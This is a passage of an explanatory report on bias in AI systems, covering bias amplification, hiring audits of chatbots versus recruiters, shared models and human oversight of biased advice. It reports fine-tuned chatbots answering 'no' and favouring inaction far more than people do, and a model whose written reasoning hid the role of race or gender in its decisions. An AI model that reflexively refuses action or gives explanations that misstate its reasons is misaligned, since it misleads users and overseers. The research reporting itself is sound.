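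Real training is less extreme, because builders mix model-written text with human text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports measurements on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57.8% of pairs about gender after further training on human text, and in 61.3% after a round of training on model-written text. The gap between how reliably it recognised men's and women's professions from short biographies also widened, from 13.2 to 15.8. Its overall accuracy on the biographies rose slightly, from 80.1% to 80.8%, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

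### Amplified compared with what

These examples compare a system with its training data. Other studies that report amplification compare a system with the world or with people, so the results mean different things.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared the ages of men and women online and in the real world. American census data shows no clear age difference between working men and women, but women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Female celebrities on the film website IMDb, for example, were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. Nine language models also associated women with youth.

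The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. The women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. The women were also younger, and the men older, than the applicants in résumés that ChatGPT had written without a name. When it scored the résumés, ChatGPT gave higher marks to older applicants, and age helped men more than women.

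This shows that ChatGPT's output was more skewed than the American workforce, but not whether it was more skewed than ChatGPT's training data, which OpenAI has not published. Given the size of the age gap among celebrities, the output might even have been less skewed than the training data. The comparison with the workforce matters more to a woman whose application gets a low score, while an engineer trying to fix the score needs to know whether the system added to the skew or only passed it on.

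*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to four language models and, as a baseline, to 285 Americans. Some were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and others set self-interest against the good of a group. People tend to think it worse to cause harm by acting than by doing nothing, and the models showed this omission bias more strongly than the participants did.

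404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports how people and models answered questions such as whether to quit a job you hate but that helps many people. People chose the option that helped others about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in the job.

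The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. In everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, reversing the question changed people's judgements by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7 points. A model may answer "no" when a user asks whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, and also when the user asks whether to stay.

To find the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, but the pretrained version did not. Neither did a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. The chatbot was more biased than people, apparently because of the fine-tuning meant to make it a good assistant and not because it had exaggerated a pattern in its pretraining text. Maier said the company had aligned the model with what it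 and its users "considered good behavior for a chatbot".

### Bias that direct questions miss

Companies also use fine-tuning to remove social bias, but a chatbot that avoids stereotypes when asked directly may still follow them in an indirect test, as GPT-4 did.

Bai and colleagues measured this hidden bias with a simple score. In one test, GPT-4 had to write "boy" or "girl" next to each of 14 school subjects. In a typical reply, it gave girls five humanities or arts subjects and two sciences, and gave boys five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score adds the share of stereotyped subjects in each list and subtracts 1:

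5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

An even split would score 0, and a completely stereotyped one would score 1. The eight chatbots showed stereotyped associations on 19 of the 21 topics. The larger ones tended to score higher, although they were better at most other things. Bai and colleagues asked the chatbots to make related decisions, such as which of two children should draw "painful" and which "joyful" in a competition. The chatbots refused in only about 20% of cases, perhaps because the decisions didn't look like questions about prejudice.

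Fine-tuning examples can teach a model to answer "not enough info" when a question invites a stereotype, but they don't necessarily change the association that made the stereotyped answer likely. Yahia and colleagues found some evidence for this inside small models. They scrambled a model's internal representation of the group in a sentence, such as "Italy", to disrupt its preference for the stereotyped word. They then restored the original signals at one point in the network at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. Signals from the pretrained model restored the preference in the fine-tuned model about as well as the fine-tuned model's own signals did, and vice versa.

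The models in that test had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights, so the result may not hold for a large chatbot. But it helps explain why a chatbot can pass one kind of test and fail another. For example, a company that checks its hiring assistant by asking whether men make better engineers will learn very little about how the assistant ranks CVs.

Fine-tuning can also overcorrect. Suppose a model scores 0.5 for bias against one group and 0.1 for bias against another, and fine-tuning lowers both scores by 0.3, to 0.2 and −0.2. A test that averages the scores would show no bias, but the model still disadvantages the first group and now favours the second.

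Fine-tuning may introduce some biases. The chatbots that Bai and colleagues tested favoured gay candidates over straight ones, and ChatGPT rated young women's résumés higher than young men's in the study by Guilbeault and colleagues. Neither study compared the chatbots with their pretrained versions, so fine-tuning may not be the cause. The evidence that fine-tuning caused the bias is stronger for the moral dilemmas, because the pretrained Llama model lacked the biases that its chatbot version showed. Training a model to avoid harm could plausibly make it too reluctant to recommend any action.

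### Training the same model on controlled data

Most of this evidence comes from comparing models that differ in several ways at once. A better experiment would change only the data. Researchers could make four copies of a large body of text, identical except that sentences about plumbers use "he" 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% of the time. They would train the same model from scratch on each copy, using several random seeds, and count how often each trained model wrote "he" about a plumber.

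If the models trained on the 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% versions of the data wrote "he" at those same rates, they would be copying the data. If the model trained on the 60% version wrote "he" 70% of the time, the model or its settings would be amplifying the skew. If the model trained on the evenly split version still wrote mostly "he", the bias would have to come from somewhere else, such as sentences about electricians or about men in general. The researchers could then fine-tune every model in two different ways and repeat the count to see how much bias each stage added or removed.

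The nearest thing so far is another part of the study by Yahia and colleagues, which compared 25 models with a billion weights each, whose builders had varied the pretraining data and kept the other settings fixed. The models had broadly similar patterns of bias, and the differences were hard to predict. On two tests, leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral but moved race scores in opposite directions. One filter for high-quality text raised the share of stereotyped choices by 3.7 points in one collection and lowered it by 1.9 points in another. Mixing two collections could produce a higher score than either did alone.

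The builders varied the sources and filters rather than the stereotypes, and the collections probably share many stereotypes, so the comparison can't show that the data hardly matters. It does show that removing a suspect source or keeping only "good" pages is an unreliable way to reduce bias.

Chance also affects the results of any such experiment. Among ten models trained on identical data with different random seeds, the overall bias score on one test varied by only 3.9 points, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. Researchers would need to train several models on each copy of the text to distinguish an effect of the data from chance, which is expensive.

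Very small models would make it affordable to test ways of removing prejudice from data before training. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes using models trained on BabyLM, a small collection of text meant to resemble what a child might encounter. The collection contains a higher proportion of toxic and hateful sentences than the text used for BERT, an older and larger Google model, and covers similar topics in similar proportions. It therefore has enough prejudice for these tests. Any method that worked would still need checking in larger models, since the larger chatbots that Bai and colleagues tested tended to have more hidden bias.

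## Whether AI is less biased than the people it would replace

A model that exaggerates the prejudices in its training data may still treat an applicant better than the recruiter who would otherwise read her CV. To find out, researchers have to compare the model with people doing the same task. The best evidence comes from hiring, where economists had been measuring recruiters' prejudice for about 20 years before anyone tested a chatbot in the same way.

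In the largest of these experiments, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented job applications to 108 big American companies between 2019 and 2021. Employers contacted roughly a quarter of the applicants, and contacted those with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

### The University of Washington test

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a widely reported test from 2024 that suggested AI was heavily biased in the same direction. The researchers took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and put names typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men at the top of each résumé. Three retrieval models, the kind search engines use to find relevant documents, turned each résumé and job description into a list of numbers,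 much as word embeddings do for single words. The researchers ranked the résumés by how similar their numbers were to the job description's, took the top 10%, and checked whether one group appeared there more often than chance would explain.

White-associated names did better in 85.1% of these tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names never did better than white men's.

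The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) reported that the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time. This figure is a share of statistical tests, so it doesn't mean that a white applicant beats an equally good Black applicant 85 times out of 100. With so many résumés, a test can detect quite a small advantage. The researchers also used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black ones, to match the American population, so some of the preference may have been for familiar names.

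No recruiters took part, so the test can't show that the models were worse than people. It is also weak evidence about chatbots, because retrieval models only measure how alike two texts are. Chatbots generate answers, and their fine-tuning usually includes some effort to stop them discriminating.

### Audits of chatbots

More recent audits of chatbots mostly lean in the opposite direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) copied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters as closely as possible, with a chatbot as the recruiter. The study gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The model saw one profile at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. A similar test compared men with women.

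The table shows some of the results in percentage points. A plus sign means that the model favoured White or male names.

| Recruiter | Share invited (race test) | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at 108 US companies | 23–25% | +1.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | −0.35 (no clear gap) | −5.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
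| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 (no clear gap) | +0.11 (no clear gap) |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models released after 2023, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 that took the gender test favoured women. Most of the racial gaps were smaller than the recruiters' 1.6 points, so on this measure the typical newer model came closer to equal treatment than the companies did. Gao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning first overcorrected for the prejudice in the pretraining text, then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that account, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, still has a sizeable gap. The audit also includes only one model from 2023, and many of the others are small or cheap versions.

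Gaps in percentage points can mislead when the share of candidates invited differs so much. GPT-3.5 Turbo invited nearly everyone, with a 2.12-point gap: it rejected about 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of White-named ones. Black-named candidates were therefore about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

Names can affect individual decisions even when the average gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini invited one candidate and rejected the other in 1,775 pairs, about 7% of the total, although only the names differed. It chose the White-named candidate in 871 of these pairs and the Black-named candidate in 904. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name has a fair complaint, even if the model rejects just as many people from the other group for the same reason.

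The direction of the bias can also depend on what the researchers ask. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but recommended lower pay for the women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that seven of ten models tested in healthcare, finance and construction were biased against men in at least one of those industries. It also notes a contrary finding and suggests that the direction may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description.

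An employer may also use both kinds of system. A company with 5,000 applications could have a retrieval model pick the 200 closest to the job description and then use a chatbot to judge those. If the retrieval model favours white men and the chatbot favours Black women, the two biases won't simply cancel out, because the chatbot can't choose anyone the retrieval model has dropped.

### How the prompt changes the result

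Gao and colleagues gave every model the same short prompt. Employers are likely to add more, such as a description of the company, and this can make a large difference.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave chatbots résumés that differed in the candidate's apparent race or gender, along with instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, interview rates barely differed. They then added details about Meta, including a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, and came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a clear bias appeared, with any model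 or company, it favoured Black candidates and women.

The bias was about as large after the researchers edited Meta's description to remove phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which had looked like an obvious cause.

Another possible reason is a change in how many candidates score close to the cut-off. Suppose a model in effect scores candidates out of 100 and gives one group an extra point. The point only changes the decision for people just below the cut-off. If 1% of candidates are that close, the gap in interview rates is one percentage point. If a stricter or differently worded prompt moves the cut-off to where 8% are that close, the gap grows to eight points, even though the model's preference is the same. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but the possibility is a good reason to test a hiring tool with the exact prompt and cut-off the company will use.

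Reading the model's explanations is a poor substitute for such a test. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but none of its written reasoning mentioned either.

The researchers had more success changing the models internally. They averaged a model's internal signals separately for texts about White people and texts about Black people, and used the difference to find a direction that represents race. If the White average on that direction is 3 and the Black average is 1, the method sets every candidate to 2, so the model can no longer easily tell the groups apart. They did the same for gender. This usually cut the gaps to under one percentage point, and always to under 2.5. Two models lost less than half a point on a test of general knowledge, though another lost 3.7 points. The company that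 makes a chatbot can make this change, but an employer without access to the chatbot's inner workings can't.

### The same candidates, judged by people and by AI

Audits such as Gao and colleagues' take their human baseline from an earlier experiment with different employers and applications. Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) instead gave people and AI the same choices in *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank. They hired 277 recruiters in Ecuador and asked each to choose between two candidates for each of ten jobs. The candidates had similar education, experience and age, but in most pairs they differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they had come from Venezuela.

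The researchers then set up teams of 277 AI recruiters, using GPT-4o-mini. One team, the Robots, received only the task. The Avatars also had to imitate the backgrounds of the human recruiters. Each Clone did the same, but saw only the pages its human counterpart had opened. A fourth team chose at random.

Abril and colleagues scored every recruiter on how consistently they agreed with a typical AI choice. If the average person scores 0 and the standard deviation among people is 1, the average scores were:

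- Robots: 1.77
- Avatars: 1.53
- Clones: 0.80
- Random choosers: −0.30

The recruiters scored closer to random choice than to any of the AI teams. A mixture of 89% random choosers and 11% Robots best matched their scores.

This could count in the recruiters' favour. As Abril and colleagues point out, the fair way to choose between two equally good candidates is to give each the same chance, whereas an AI recruiter with a slight bias towards one type of candidate may choose that type every time. But if one candidate in each pair had been clearly better, choosing at random would have meant rejecting the better one half the time. The score also measures agreement with AI, not discrimination. A recruiter who always rejected Venezuelans could get a low score if the AI usually chose them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the recruiters or the AI were more prejudiced.

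*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) measured the effect of group membership more directly, mostly outside hiring. The study ran 43,200 simulations with five models from OpenAI and Google, and put the same kinds of questions to 1,000 people. Each question described a person and asked for a decision that depended on trust, such as how much to lend a business owner or how long to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's age, gender and religion, and how competent, kind and honest they seemed.

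In the study mentioned earlier, the models shared people's standards but applied them more rigidly. On average, the models rated a manager's competence 3.58 points higher when a description made the manager seem competent rather than incompetent, compared with 1.57 points for people. People also tended to assume that someone competent was kind and honest, while the models judged these qualities more separately.

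Group membership made little difference to the models' decisions about babysitters and managers, but it affected their decisions about money. Most models offered men about $5,000 more than women as a business loan. They also offered Jewish applicants between $2,000 and $14,000 more than Christian ones, depending on the model. The effects on people's decisions were weaker and less consistent.

Lerman and Dover conclude that the models were more biased than people. They may be right about the loans, but the comparison is uneven because each model made about 1,700 judgements in each scenario, while only about 200 people took part in each. The people's answers also varied a lot, so they could have favoured male borrowers without this showing clearly in the results. The experiment does establish that the models were consistent in their bias. It also shows that the direction of a model's bias doesn't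 carry over from one task to another, since most of these models favoured men for loans while most chatbots in the hiring audits favoured women for jobs.

### Experiments in real recruitment

Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in the largest field experiment on AI in hiring, though it is often cited as evidence that AI makes better or fairer decisions. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standardised test and decided whether to make an offer.

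Of the applicants interviewed by AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people, a 12% increase. Those interviewed by AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. This suggests that recruiters weren't just more lenient towards them, since leniency would probably have led to more of those hires dropping out.

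The likely reason is that the AI interviews were more consistent. They covered more of the required topics on average, and a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) attributes much of the benefit to removing differences between interviewers. In the earlier example of 100 interviewers, removing those differences would reduce the noise in each score but would not affect a prejudice they all share.

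The evidence on bias comes from a survey of applicants, in which 3.30% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by people. It matters if fewer applicants feel mistreated, but the survey can't show whether women received a fairer share of the offers, which human recruiters still made.

About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that results from one company, one labour market and one type of job may not hold elsewhere. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended.

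*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), by contrast, found that recruiters in Denmark were fairer than an algorithm. The study examined 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. The algorithm recommended 100 people for each job, and recruiters could use the list or search the database themselves. The recruiters could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

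The researchers divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected. A ratio of 1 means women and men were selected at the same rate, and 0.7 means that if 10% of the men were selected, 7% of the women were. The ratio was 0.70 for the algorithm's top recommendations, 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the list, and 0.85 for those who looked at it and then searched further.

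Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the last two figures may partly reflect different kinds of jobs. But on the jobs where they used it, the algorithm's top picks alone would have had a ratio of 0.71, so the recruiters improved the ratio considerably by correcting some of the algorithm's bias. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm had learned from data from a time when recruiters could still see names and photographs. Recruiters can also follow biased advice, however.

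### One model used by many employers

Even if a model is less biased than the average recruiter, it could do more harm if many employers use it. An applicant rejected by a prejudiced manager can apply to another company, but if both companies use the same model, it may make the same mistake about her twice.

Suppose qualified women and men each apply to five employers. Human recruiters wrongly reject 25% of the women and 15% of the men, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five reject a given woman is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A shared model rejects only 12% of the women and 8% of the men, but it gives each person the same answer at every employer, so all five employers reject the same 12% of women and 8% of men.

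| | Wrongly rejected by one employer | Rejected by all five, per 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Women, separate recruiters | 25% | 10 |
| Men, separate recruiters | 15% | 1 |
| Women, shared model | 12% | 1,200 |
| Men, shared model | 8% | 800 |

The model makes about half as many mistakes as the recruiters and has a smaller gap between women and men. But it leaves 1,200 qualified women without a single interview, compared with 10 under the recruiters. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that excluding people this way is unfair to them even if the system is accurate overall.

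Real cases are less extreme, because employers want different things and rarely use identical models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4 million applications that the hiring-software company Pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning ability. Pymetrics built a model for each job by comparing the scores of the employer's current staff with those of other players. It usually kept an applicant's scores for 330 days and reused them for other jobs.

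Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. When Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on the applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent, the results were close to what independent decisions would produce.

That contrast probably overstates the difference between people and algorithms. Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ, and separate recruiters would also tend to reject someone poorly suited to all ten jobs. But the rejected applicants were probably suited to some jobs. When the researchers ran the scores of 939 people through 495 Pymetrics models, every person received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. An applicant would have had to apply for about 25 jobs to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere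 to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

An average can hide bias, as it does in the same data. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the rule is meant for individual jobs. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, about 11% violated the rule for Black applicants, and those jobs received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

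Mullainathan argues that algorithms are easier to fix than people, which gives a shared model one advantage. Correcting it once would help applicants at all five employers, whereas five prejudiced managers would each have to change. Until someone finds the fault, though, applicants are better off if employers use different models. The audits suggest this would help, since the models often disagree about the same kinds of people.

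### What a fair comparison needs

People and AI should judge the same cases when their biases are compared. Otherwise, a difference in results may come from differences in the candidates, the jobs or the question asked. The Ecuador experiment met this condition, but Gao and colleagues could only compare their chatbots with recruiters who had seen different applications.

There should also be a right answer to check the judgements against. Researchers who run tests with paired names know that the name shouldn't matter, but not whether the model can recognise a good candidate. A tool that invited candidates to interview at random would have no bias on average, but would be useless to the employer.

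Finally, the comparison has to cover the whole process, because applicants can drop out or be rejected before the stage researchers measure. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) came closest to meeting all three conditions. The researchers advertised real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to an automated interview, recorded online without a live interviewer. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 interviews, and the researchers looked up the applicants' careers a year later.

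The AI tool gave women and members of underrepresented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. Shortlists based on its scores contained over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority candidates. Its scores were also at least twice as good at predicting whether a candidate would have a job a year later and how senior it would be. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, while the AI's stayed stable. A candidate's first answer also influenced how the recruiters scored the rest, whereas the AI seemed to judge each answer more independently.

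Having a good job a year later is an imperfect measure of ability. Other employers may have their own prejudices, and some may have used the same tool, since most of the 100 largest American companies do. Still, this is some of the best evidence that an AI system can be fairer and more accurate than recruiters.

The automated interviews themselves had the opposite effect. Only about 40% of the applicants invited to one completed it, while about 85% of those who faced no interview continued with their application. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one, but there was no such difference without an interview. A separate survey suggested that people found automated interviews less fair and expected more competition. A company that compared only the scores would see the women the AI had added to the shortlist, but not those who had given up before being scored. It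 might do better to hold live interviews, which put off fewer people, and have the AI score the recordings. However, Avery and colleagues tested the tool's scoring only on automated interviews.

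## Whether people notice and correct a biased system

Companies that use AI in hiring usually leave the final decision to a person. In a survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Human review protects applicants only if reviewers notice a bias and act against it. The Danish recruiters described earlier corrected part of their algorithm's bias, but they could search the whole database themselves, whereas many reviewers see little beyond what the AI recommends. Researchers have tested human review by giving people advice that the researchers knew was biased. People followed it almost completely in some experiments and barely at all in others.

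### Learning to see sad faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants on whether a biased AI changes people's own judgement, as well as the answers they settle on after seeing its advice.

They began with 50 people, who looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. Most of this bias came in the first quarter of the trials, when people answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time, and it then faded.

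The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It then answered "more sad" for 65.3% of 300 new sets. The same network was 96% accurate and almost unbiased when trained on correct answers, so its design alone did not cause the skew. The people's answers were right only 63% of the time, which probably led the network to favour the more common answer, as in the earlier example of "she" and "he". When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time.

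Another 50 people then judged 150 sets alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For the next 300 sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the two disagreed, they changed their answer 32.7% of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, also shifted, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4% in the last.

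To see whether people would pass on a bias in the same way, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 participants who studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. These participants answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not clearly different from the first group. The researchers also switched the labels, so that some people believed the network was a person and others believed a person's answers came from an AI.

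| Source of the answers | Label | Answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (no clear change) |

The label mattered most when people decided whether to defer. They deferred to human answers labelled "AI" about as often as to the network itself. What they learned over time depended on both the label and the answers. The network's answers were also more biased than the human ones, so the experiment doesn't show that people learn more bias from a machine than from an equally biased person.

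### Accurate advice and unnoticed influence

In a second experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Each person worked with three simple programs. One was always correct, one made random errors, and one gave answers about 25 points too high. People made their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the program before they saw its answer, so they couldn't copy it.

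With the biased program, people's own estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were small but grew with practice. In separate groups that used a single program for longer, the biased one added 5.0 points of bias and the accurate one cut the average error by 3.6 points.

People said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. This is a problem for human review because a reviewer who thinks she has discounted a biased tool has little reason to recheck her own judgement.

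A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for photographs of a financial manager. Participants saw these images three at a time for a second and a half. When asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, they picked a white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before they saw the images. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. Nobody knows for certain what the right percentage would be, and Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long such effects last.

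### Choosing from a biased shortlist

Choosing whom to interview is very different from judging dots. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so a participant who was paying attention had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

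Each participant chose candidates first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate level on bias in real retrieval models, measured with the method from Wilson and Caliskan's earlier résumé test. Severely biased advice recommended candidates from only one group. The table shows the results for the better-paid jobs.

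| Advice | AI recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants who chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People also followed biased advice closely for the lower-paid jobs. Without AI advice, they showed no clear racial preference, so the applicants in this experiment would have been better off if reviewers had worked alone. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

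However, the study's design made the AI's advice easy to accept. The four candidates were equally good, so a participant lost nothing by following it. Each participant also saw only one case at each level of bias, and a single shortlist can't show whether a tool favours a group. The participants came from an online panel, so few would have had a professional recruiter's experience of disagreeing with a tool.

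A low opinion of the advice only partly protected people from its bias. Among people who called the recommendations poor, those given advice severely biased against White candidates were still 44.6% less likely to choose mostly White candidates for a better-paid job than with no advice. People who said the advice wasn't important to them changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias followed the usual stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it matters because many of the chatbots in recent hiring audits favoured Black candidates and women, and a reviewer watching for bias against those groups could miss bias in their favour.

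Some participants took an implicit association test about race and status before they chose. Choices that went against the stereotype were then about 13% more common, which the university reported as a 13% drop in bias. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because although there was an overall pattern, none of the direct comparisons between people who took the test first and those who took it afterwards was statistically significant. Test scores didn't predict anyone's choices either, so if taking the test helped, it may have just reminded people that stereotypes exist. A company could try this cheaply, but shouldn't rely on it.

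### Professionals who made little use of AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. These participants make such decisions for a living, and they behaved very differently.

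The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done two tasks. In one they added up numbers for five minutes, and in the other they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained models to predict the results from each person's characteristics. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both out. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the models. They earned more if the applicant they chose had added more numbers or repaid more money.

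The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally, even though the researchers had told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They followed both only weakly. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model's recommendation.

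Even weak influence changed who benefited. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model and shifted to men when they used the generic one. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model didn't remove people's existing nationality bias.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), the full report on this study, explains how even a fair system could increase discrimination. Suppose a manager will hire a woman over a man only if she seems at least two points better, and her true score is 7 and his is 6. If a fair and perfectly accurate AI reports those scores, the manager hires the man. Without the AI, the manager has to guess, and might guess 8 for her and 5 for him and hire her. Accurate scores would prevent such errors, which sometimes lead a prejudiced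 manager to hire the better candidate.

The experiment found no sign of this. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI. But people who hardly use a model's scores can't use them to discriminate more precisely, so the danger may be greater where reviewers pay more attention to the AI.

### Advice that reverses a stereotype

If people can pick up a bias from AI, they might also lose one. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, tested this in four experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose the traits that fitted their first impressions. In the first two experiments, they chose two traits from a list of six, of which two were strongly associated with men, two with women and two with neither.

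Working alone, people tended to choose stereotypically masculine traits for men and stereotypically feminine traits for women. The researchers then highlighted two traits for each face and said that an AI had recommended them. When the highlighted traits fitted the stereotype, people's choices became more stereotyped. When the researchers swapped the highlighted traits between men and women, people gave men more feminine traits than they gave women.

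Advice that challenged gender stereotypes influenced people less than advice that followed them. In the second experiment, with 191 people, Allan and colleagues measured how much the traits participants chose for men and women differed, and compared this with the difference in the AI's advice. Participants took on 46% of the bias in stereotyped advice, but 29% of the bias in advice that went against the stereotype. They accepted male-typed traits for women as readily as female-typed ones, but were more reluctant to accept female-typed traits for men.

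In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each person's character, based on traits the researchers had supplied. Participants' stereotyping again grew or reversed depending on the traits. The descriptions persuaded participants to go against a stereotype more effectively than the bare highlights did, so giving a reason may make advice more persuasive when it contradicts what someone already thinks.

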